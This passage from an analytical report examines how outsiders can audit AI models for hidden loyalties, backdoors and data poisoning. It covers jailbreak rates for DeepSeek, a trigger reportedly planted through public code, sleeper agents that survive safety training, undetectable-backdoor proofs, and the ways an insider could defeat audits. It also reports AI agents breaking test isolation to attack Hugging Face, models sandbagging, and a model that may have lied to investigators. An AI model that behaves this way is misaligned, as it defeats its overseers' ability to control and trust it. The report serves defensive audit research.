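None of these studies reports a hidden function that China or any other state planted in a released model. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the scanners cover a narrow class of backdoors and researchers have tested them mainly on small models.

CAISI found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models that anyone can exploit, so they aren't evidence of a backdoor or of loyalty to Beijing. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Not every Chinese model has these weaknesses. In 2026, none of the publicly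 available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2.

Banerjee and Aarne imagine a more targeted attack, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding model so that it adds subtle flaws only to American software. CrowdStrike's method could in principle detect this, and its prompts included several American companies and US-based customers. Its examples of words that made DeepSeek's code less secure are groups that the Chinese government disfavors, not American companies. That fits a side effect of political training better than sabotage of a foreign rival, although a saboteur might choose a condition that these prompts didn't include.

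### The trigger in public code

In the best-known account of a trigger in a Chinese model, a private individual known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 through text in public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne state this as fact, but their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. The account is plausible, since developers do train on public code and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple trigger, but it shouldn't count as independently confirmed.

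The open weights would allow a partial check. An auditor could run R1 offline, so that it couldn't look up the text in the repository, and compare its answers with and without Pliny's trigger. The auditor should also try the trigger on models that predate Pliny's post, since an unusual phrase can sometimes get past a model's safeguards without any poisoning. Proving that the text was in R1's training data would still require the data itself.

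Even if the account is accurate, the trigger served no state, and anyone who knew it could use it. The incident would mainly show that an outsider can influence a company's training data without its help. The same applies to American developers, who also train on public code.

### The same tests on American and European models

American models show Chinese influence too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intending it, because developers commonly train on text that includes Chinese state media.

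American models also refused 22.9% of the requests about China in Liu and colleagues' swap test. The study doesn't establish why, but the models may have learned to be careful about political organizing where it is dangerous. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Amazon's Nova was the only Western model much more likely to censor subjects sensitive to the CCP, by 38 points. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China (83%) than when they were benign (70%).

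A fair comparison also requires testing whether American models protect the American government. Liu and colleagues' test provides some evidence, because its foreign cities included Washington and Atlanta. The American models refused none of the requests involving those cities, including the ones critical of the government. But a model can favor a country without refusing anything, as the "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama suggests. CAISI's published scores cover only CCP talking points, not American equivalents.

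This research includes few European models. There are none in Pan and Xu's study, Liu and colleagues' study, or CAISI's comparisons for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking, so the results don't show whether European models are any more neutral.

### What the weights leave out

An auditor with downloaded weights can run millions of swap tests without the developer seeing the questions or changing the model partway through. They can also write the start of the model's answer, read its activations, steer it and train it further. Outsiders can usually do little of this with a closed American model, so a Chinese open-weight model is in some respects easier to audit.

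Being able to change the model can create false confidence. The campaign could train its copy to discuss Tiananmen Square freely, but that wouldn't show the training had removed a backdoor. Microsoft notes that in Anthropic's experiments with sleeper agents, several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior.

The download for a Chinese open-weight model normally doesn't include the training data, the instructions for scoring answers or the versions saved during training. Without the data, an auditor can't search for poisoned examples or find out who supplied them. Without the saved versions, the auditor can't tell whether a political slant appeared during pretraining, when the model learned from Chinese text, or later, when staff trained it to comply with the law.

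## What outside auditors are allowed to see

Anyone can study the weights of an open model, but an outside auditor of a closed model sees only what its developer agrees to show. For the party worker's assistant, the developer might give the auditor only an ordinary customer account, or it might also share the training data and the staff's messages and let the auditor interview the people who built the assistant.

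### From the public interface to the staff

| What the auditor gets | What becomes possible | What the auditor still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Swap tests, direct questions, investigator agents, comparing answers with another model's | Tell which component causes a slant |
| An interface without safety filters, ideally with output probabilities | Testing the bare model, prefill attacks, text completion without the chat format, measuring small differences in probabilities | Find a loyalty whose activation condition the prompts never meet |
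| Fine-tuning access | Checking whether the model learns to favor one person unusually easily | See what the training changed inside the model |
| Activations and weights | Probes, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, steering, scanning for triggers | Tell a planted feature from one that the model picked up by accident |
| Earlier checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Model diffing, dating the change | Find a loyalty that was already there in the earliest version supplied |
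| Training data and code | Searching for poisoned examples, tracing a behavior to its sources, running swap tests on the reward model | Check that the developer really trained on this data |
| Internal records and staff | Finding out who changed what, and perhaps why | Rule out forged records or a coordinated lie |

A developer can grant these kinds of access in any order. For example, it could show its training records to an auditor who has no access to the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes the last two rows of the table as "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and deployed the system. Grey-box access is anything between black-box and white-box access, such as output probabilities or a few activations.

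### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box and outside-the-box access. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, which is a poor way to find backdoors. The auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

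An auditor who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input or the activations affects the output. Software can use these gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose a failure that is hard to trigger with text.

White-box access could in principle also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters conservative and liberal users differently. Black-box tests can only add more examples in which it doesn't. But if no classifier can tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adapting to the user's politics. This argument would rarely rule out a loyalty to someone famous, such as a governor, because even a model without that loyalty represents the governor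 in its activations whenever the governor comes up.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and measure what the system does in practice. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs deeper access, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

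Experiments with planted behaviors support giving auditors more than black-box access, but they give weaker support for white-box tools in particular. The one team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game had only black-box access. But the best black-box techniques beat the white-box tools on AuditBench, and searching the training data worked best in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. An auditor looking for a narrow loyalty who must choose between the weights and the training data should probably choose the data.

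### Security, trade secrets and cost

Developers worry that auditors will leak the weights or reveal how a model was made. Leaked weights are also a safety risk, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Privacy law may restrict access to some of the data, and export controls may restrict which foreign nationals can see certain information. Some companies have also argued that deeper access is unnecessary. Google, for example, claimed in its 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who cite this claim, call it unsubstantiated.

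Several proposals would give auditors access without letting the weights leave the developer's servers. An auditor could send analysis programs through an interface that runs them on the model and returns the results. The auditor could practice writing those programs on a mock model and mock data. Returning some results would be risky because certain combinations of weights and activations let someone reconstruct the weights. The developer would need a way to object to a request, and a third party would have to settle any dispute.

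Alternatively, auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for breaches. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and employs more than 300 of them from about 80 countries. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors are, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

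These arrangements protect the developer, but an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty needs protection too. If the tests run on the developer's computers, someone there may be able to read the questions and prepare the model for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes secure environments that also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software for this using secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a chip, but so far only on small models that aren't in commercial use.

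Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough kind several million dollars a year. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford either. The staff time needed to answer an auditor's questions just before a release may be harder to spare.

### When the suspect runs the company

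Outside auditors usually assume that the developer wants to know about a fault, or at least has no personal stake in hiding it. This is reasonable if a foreign spy tampered with the assistant, but not if the assistant is loyal to the developer's chief executive, because the people who negotiate the audit may work for that executive.

The executive could weaken the audit without forging anything. They could hire an evaluator that specializes in biological weapons, supply a version of the model from before the tampering, or allow only two weeks of tests just before the release. If the auditor still found something odd, the executive could remove it from the published report as a trade secret. Each of these decisions also has ordinary business reasons, so none would look suspicious. An insider could go further and tamper with the audit itself.

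Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the main threats to AI integrity, alongside states, terrorists and misaligned AI agents. But some of their proposals, including voluntary security standards for developers, depend on the company's cooperation. A disloyal chief executive, unlike a disloyal engineer, could refuse such a standard on the company's behalf.

An audit aimed at the company's leaders needs terms that those leaders can't set alone. The auditor should choose the candidate principals and scenarios, test the deployed version, and be able to publish at least the fact that the company withheld something. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. They would also prefer that someone other than the audited company fund the more demanding audits.

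### What evaluators have received

Brundage and colleagues describe the state of outside assessment in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer, and a few got early or privileged access. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release, and some developers they worked with also shared internal documents and the models' written reasoning. White-box access was still very limited. Taking part was voluntary, contracts were usually confidential, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators reassess them.

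Access seems to have widened a little in 2026. Early that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable models and some internal information, according to an AI-written PulseAugur summary titled *METR*. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission, which is a different question from whether they have hidden loyalties.

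The terms of another METR investigation are public in unusual detail. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which ordinary customers never see. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

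OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigators could examine and could redact any non-public information. It limited the published report to 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. But METR could disclose these terms, and it stated at the top of the published report that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after the first two-day visit, the second time to supply a more complete set of transcripts.

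The arrangement seems to have worked fairly well for this incident, but it would have been much weaker as a loyalty audit. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. The investigation also didn't cover whether that model might influence later ones, for example by generating their training data, which is one way a loyalty could spread.

METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze the transcripts, and METR says it can't rule out that Sol lied. An auditor who suspects a developer's models of serving its chief executive shouldn't let one of those models choose which evidence people read.

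METR says it worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on invitations would feel this pressure far more if it were about to accuse the person who issues them.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, wrote the paper with many outside co-authors, several of whom work for organizations that evaluate models and might gain business from its proposals.

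| Level | Length | Main access | When it might be feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with written reasoning, output probabilities and filters that the auditor can switch off | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs and data, safety documents, staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
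| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, safety-related messages, any employee | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. These are sensible first steps for many risks. But a level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and a level 2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. If the chief executive is the suspect, the auditor needs to test that assumption.

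Level 3 should catch most concealment. But Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to exploit every loophole wouldn't rely on level 3 when the stakes are very high. Only level 4 is meant to withstand determined deception by the company.

A level 2 audit could still find a loyalty that a junior employee planted. It could also catch a careless executive, because it includes a check that the audited model matches the deployed one. Level 2 audits would be better at finding hidden loyalties if auditors got all the fine-tuning data, instead of a subset chosen with other risks in mind.

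### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, also calls for independent outside evaluators. It makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the company can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code. These powers took effect in August 2026, and they matter for detecting hidden loyalties because a chief executive can't lawfully refuse the inspectors access.

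California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law also bars retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and neither law requires an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

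None of these rules specifically requires a test for secret loyalties. The EU code names four risks that every company following it must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A secret loyalty might fall under either of the last two. Brundage and colleagues include sabotage of AI systems under information security, which all three sets of rules cover. But a company usually defines a security breach as something its leaders didn't authorize.

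### Loyalty tests in developers' own reports

The main laboratories don't seem to routinely include tests for loyalty to the company or its leaders in their published system cards and risk reports. The closest tests measure other things. Anthropic and OpenAI measure political slant. Anthropic's sabotage risk report, which METR reviewed, assesses whether a model might undermine its developer, but a model loyal to the chief executive could do exactly what the chief executive wants. Anthropic's researchers have also helped build models that flatter the company's staff, but only to test auditing tools.

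The most direct evidence comes from two studies by outsiders, Finke and Casper's study of news stories and Lehr and colleagues' tests with chief executives. Both studies measured open favoritism, so neither could show whether a model would secretly act for one of these people.

A laboratory may have run a test without publishing the result. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit methods and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators. A laboratory could easily add a basic swap test that gives the model chances to help the laboratory's executives or a competitor's, with and without the usual system prompt. Readers would have more reason to trust the result if an outside evaluator wrote the scenarios and the laboratory agreed in advance to publish the scores.

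### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who can explain what the documents mean and what is missing from them. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how freely employees could do this.

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

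Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the account for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove that access. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three also denied leaking concerns to the press about the company's ability to monitor its Astra model.

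*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the three firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It gave no public details of what each person had done.

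Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and a company may be unable to discuss individual employees publicly. But if Korbak's account is accurate, someone can lose their job over conversations with an auditor without learning which part of those conversations broke a rule. In their letter, the three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up. Forlini reports that they also feared OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

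Nobody involved has alleged a secret loyalty, but an engineer who noticed strange training data about the chief executive would probably think about these dismissals before mentioning it to an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want written agreements that specify what auditors may examine, with independent mediation of disputes. If such an agreement also listed what employees may tell the auditor, a mediator could check whether someone had broken a rule that existed before the conversation.

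## Which audits an insider could defeat

Every audit relies on something the auditor doesn't verify. An auditor who reads the training data trusts that the developer trained the model on that data, and one who compares two models trusts that the older one has no hidden loyalty. Whether an insider can defeat an audit depends mostly on whether their job lets them tamper with what the auditor trusts.

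### Someone who supplies data

A contractor who writes example conversations undermines the assumption that the data is honest. If the examples look harmless, reading them won't reveal the problem. But the contractor doesn't control the model, the tests or the reference model, so audits that rely on those are still sound. The examples also stay in the developer's records, ideally with the contractor's name attached.

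One experiment suggests that testing a model can help when its training data is uninformative. Shenoy and colleagues tried their introspection adapter, the add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, on nine models trained to comply with encrypted harmful requests. Anyone reading the training data would have seen only harmless or encrypted text. In 57.8% of runs, a list of five guesses based on the adapter's output included the hidden behavior. This happened at least once for seven of the nine models.

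### Someone who runs fine-tuning

An engineer who trains the party worker's assistant can change its weights, and may also give the auditor the "clean" earlier version. In that case, the auditor has no reliable baseline for model diffing. The engineer might also train the assistant on examples that are never recorded.

The auditor can still use versions of the model that other people stored, logs of computing jobs, and models that predate the engineer's access. Checksums can show whether the model serving customers matches an approved file. Banerjee and Aarne concede that this check is much harder during training, because the weights keep changing and no fixed file exists to compare them with.

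Junior staff can do real damage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, mentions a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Few details are public, and sabotaging training is easier than planting a loyalty.

### Someone who runs the safety tests

An insider who runs the tests undermines the assumption that the monitor is uncompromised. They choose the scenarios, set the thresholds and decide which transcripts other people read. They could also defeat the audit without falsifying a result, by telling a colleague what the tests are so that the colleague can rework the model until it passes.

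The model remains as evidence, as do the raw transcripts if the tester can't delete them. Someone else can rerun the tests and add new ones. A manager could also check the tester by secretly adding a model with a known loyalty to the queue and seeing whether the tester reports it.

### A senior executive

An executive may be able to undermine all these assumptions, including the further one that customers use the same model that was audited. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite the precedent of Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which cars ran cleaner during official tests than on the road, so regulators were in effect testing a different product.

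The most useful evidence is evidence the executive doesn't control, such as answers that customers saved, a cloud provider's logs, results that an outside auditor stored elsewhere, and the memories of former employees. An auditor can also send the same prompts to the audited copy and the public product. This would expose a crude substitution, but might miss one where the two models differ only when a prompt mentions the governor.

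### An outside state with a recruited employee

An employee recruited by a state can undermine whatever their job gives them access to. The state adds money, expertise and patience, and if it recruits two employees, it may also defeat a rule that one must check the other's work. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI systems.

Even so, this case could be easier to audit than one involving a disloyal chief executive. The company's leaders would normally want to find the spy, so they would have a reason to open every record. There may also be payments and messages between the employee and the foreign service that a counterintelligence agency could find without testing the model.

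### Planted behaviors that survive safety training

Ordinary safety training may not remove a loyalty that a developer can't find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, then gave them several standard kinds of safety training. The backdoors often survived, particularly in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer even though the backdoor remained.

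These were simple behaviors that the researchers had planted themselves. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) summarizes this research as showing that conditional behavior can survive some later tuning, and warns against treating laboratory demonstrations as evidence that any released model is malicious.

Later work hasn't solved the removal problem. Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can weaken a backdoor, but that defenders can't be certain the model is clean afterward. Detection has gone better in some cases. MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2024 probes identified the sleeper agents' bad behavior almost perfectly, so an auditor with white-box access can sometimes detect a behavior that survives training.

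### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that gets the loan approved.

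The backdoor counts as undetectable if, for every test that a computer can run in a reasonable time,

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)| ≈ 0

The difference becomes vanishingly small as the key gets longer. In terms of AUROC, every such test scores about 0.5.

A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, an auditor with only black-box access can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. Some of these backdoors also survive further training.

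The result for white-box auditors is much narrower, covering two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the correct method and data but secretly rigs the random numbers that training starts from. An auditor who has the weights, the data and even those numbers can't detect the backdoor. Both results assume, as cryptographers generally believe, that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems efficiently.

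The proof shows that a trainer can build some undetectable backdoors, but not that every loyalty in a language model is undetectable. It doesn't cover backdoors built in other ways. The white-box result doesn't cover large language models. The black-box result applies even to very complicated models, but only to backdoors whose activating inputs nobody could find without the key. The governor's assistant responds to a reporter with damaging documents, which is a situation anyone can describe. A loyalty that depends on a secret password is closer to what the proof covers.

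How the insider gets access also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a model can learn from labeled examples which inputs set off a backdoor, then so can a defender with as many examples and access to the model.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the hidden rule was simple, the backdoored models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing, so the attack failed as well as the defense. But the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which an auditor of a secret loyalty usually lacks. The result would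 be more useful after users had reported several suspicious answers. It also doesn't cover insiders who can edit the weights directly, which is how earlier work cited by Kaneko built cryptographic backdoors into language-model components.

Defenders may sometimes be able to remove a backdoor they can't find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible for some tasks whose correct answers have certain kinds of mathematical structure. Advice about a hostile reporter has no obvious structure of that kind.

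### What the insider has to get right

An insider who avoids detection can still fail if the model learns some other goal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that some people would probably accept that risk, even at very poor odds, for the chance of a loyal superintelligence. A more careful insider would test whether the loyalty took hold, and those test runs can leave records.

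The loyalty must also survive later training, because developers continue to train models after release and the insider may not control those stages. Hubinger and colleagues showed that simple behaviors can survive some further training, but nobody seems to have shown the same for a model that plans on a principal's behalf.

Most insiders would need help with the technical work, and human accomplices can confess. An AI assistant won't confess out of guilt, but the insider has to give it instructions, and Banerjee argues that companies could catch many attempts by monitoring what their staff write to AI systems that do research. That seems sensible for a junior engineer using the company's own systems. It is less reassuring if the insider can use a model elsewhere or is an executive who controls the logs.

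If the model takes orders from its principal, an auditor could pose as that person and see whether the model's behavior changes, though this may fail if the model expects a password.

The threat of punishment may deter some insiders, but US law is unclear in some cases. Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under a computer fraud law, but to their knowledge no court has tested whether it covers an employee who subverts a model using authorized access.

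### Can defenders rehearse the attack?

Banerjee argues that the method used to plant a loyalty might also give defenders a way to detect one. Defenders who match the attacker in capability and computing power can carry out the same attack on their own models, study the traces it leaves, and look for those traces in other models. Banerjee claims only that such traces may exist, and calls this a weak claim.

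Introspection adapters are probably the best evidence for rehearsing audits on planted behaviors, because Shenoy and colleagues built them by planting known behaviors in other models. They tried one on the two models that hid their abilities from the human team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. It reported sandbagging in 33% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't sandbagging. The signal is real, but there are many false alarms, and the adapters' weakness with behaviors that predate them limits what auditors can learn from a rehearsal.

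Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI, the largest practice audit so far, which started in 2020. Government testers produced 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams used some of the models to build detectors, and the testers ran those detectors on models the teams had not seen.

The detectors learned useful signatures, but often ones specific to the models they were trained on. Many were very sensitive to ordinary training choices, such as how long a model had been trained. Methods that looked for statistical oddities in the weights became less effective as models grew. Some clean models had developed flaws that resembled backdoors, which caused false alarms. Only 194 of the models came from the rounds on large language models, and none had more than 9 billion parameters.

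One of the program's experiments shows how fragile a signature can be. Researchers used labeled examples to train linear probes to recognize when a language model's backdoor was active. The probes' average AUROC was 0.998 for backdoors trained in one way, but 0.865 when the researchers arranged the backdoors' training examples differently.

Banerjee's argument therefore holds best when the insider uses a method the defenders have rehearsed against. An insider who knows about the rehearsal can choose another method, and Duddu and colleagues have already built models that evade current audits. The developer could keep its detectors secret from the people who train models, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that this sort of secrecy slows work and gives more power to the few people who know everything, and one of them could be the attacker.

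Rehearsals are still worthwhile because developers can learn from them how often their audits miss an attack. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organize exercises in which outside companies try to poison frontier models. A developer would learn more about its defenses from an audit that missed the poisoning than from another audit that found nothing in a model nobody had tampered with.

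### Protecting the audit's independence

| Measure | What it makes harder | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors with their own tools | Choosing easy tests or grading them leniently | METR investigated agents at OpenAI in 2026, but used an OpenAI model to analyze transcripts |
| Approval by several people, including for executives' changes | Altering data, weights or prompts alone | xAI had a review process for prompts, which someone bypassed; no developer seems to have shown that its rules bind the chief executive |
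| Surprise timing | Preparing a special model for the audit | Proposed for the most demanding audits; there seems to be no public example at a frontier developer |
| Duplicate audits | Hiding a loyalty by compromising one team | Four teams audited the same model in Anthropic's 2025 game, and three found its hidden objective |
| Protected reporting by staff | Silencing a colleague who notices something | California bars retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers; the OpenAI dismissals show how hard it can be to tell retaliation from discipline |

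Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each new deployment, and that someone independent verify that the deployed model is the approved one. This can constrain a chief executive only if at least one of those people is someone the chief executive can't fire or overrule. A board member might qualify, unless the chief executive also controls the board.

An auditor who wants to run surprise audits has to arrange access in advance. If the auditor has to request a copy of the model each time, an insider has time to prepare a substitute. It would be better if the auditor could take a copy from the servers that customers are using, on a day the auditor chooses.

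A duplicate audit helps only if the two teams are likely to miss different things. If each has a 50% chance of finding a loyalty and their failures are independent, at least one will find it 75% of the time. If they use the same tools and scenarios, the chance may stay close to 50%. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which is some support for variety. Its testers also ran the detectors on isolated government machines, which shows that large-scale testing on hidden models is practical. A loyalty audit would also have to hide its questions from the developer.

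Staff may notice things that no scheduled audit covers, such as an unexplained training job or an executive asking for unusual access. An engineer who notices one has only a suspicion, and may not know whether it counts as a catastrophic danger under California's law. Whistleblower protection would work better if it also covered honest reports that turn out to be wrong, and if staff could report directly to an auditor whom the company's executives can't dismiss.
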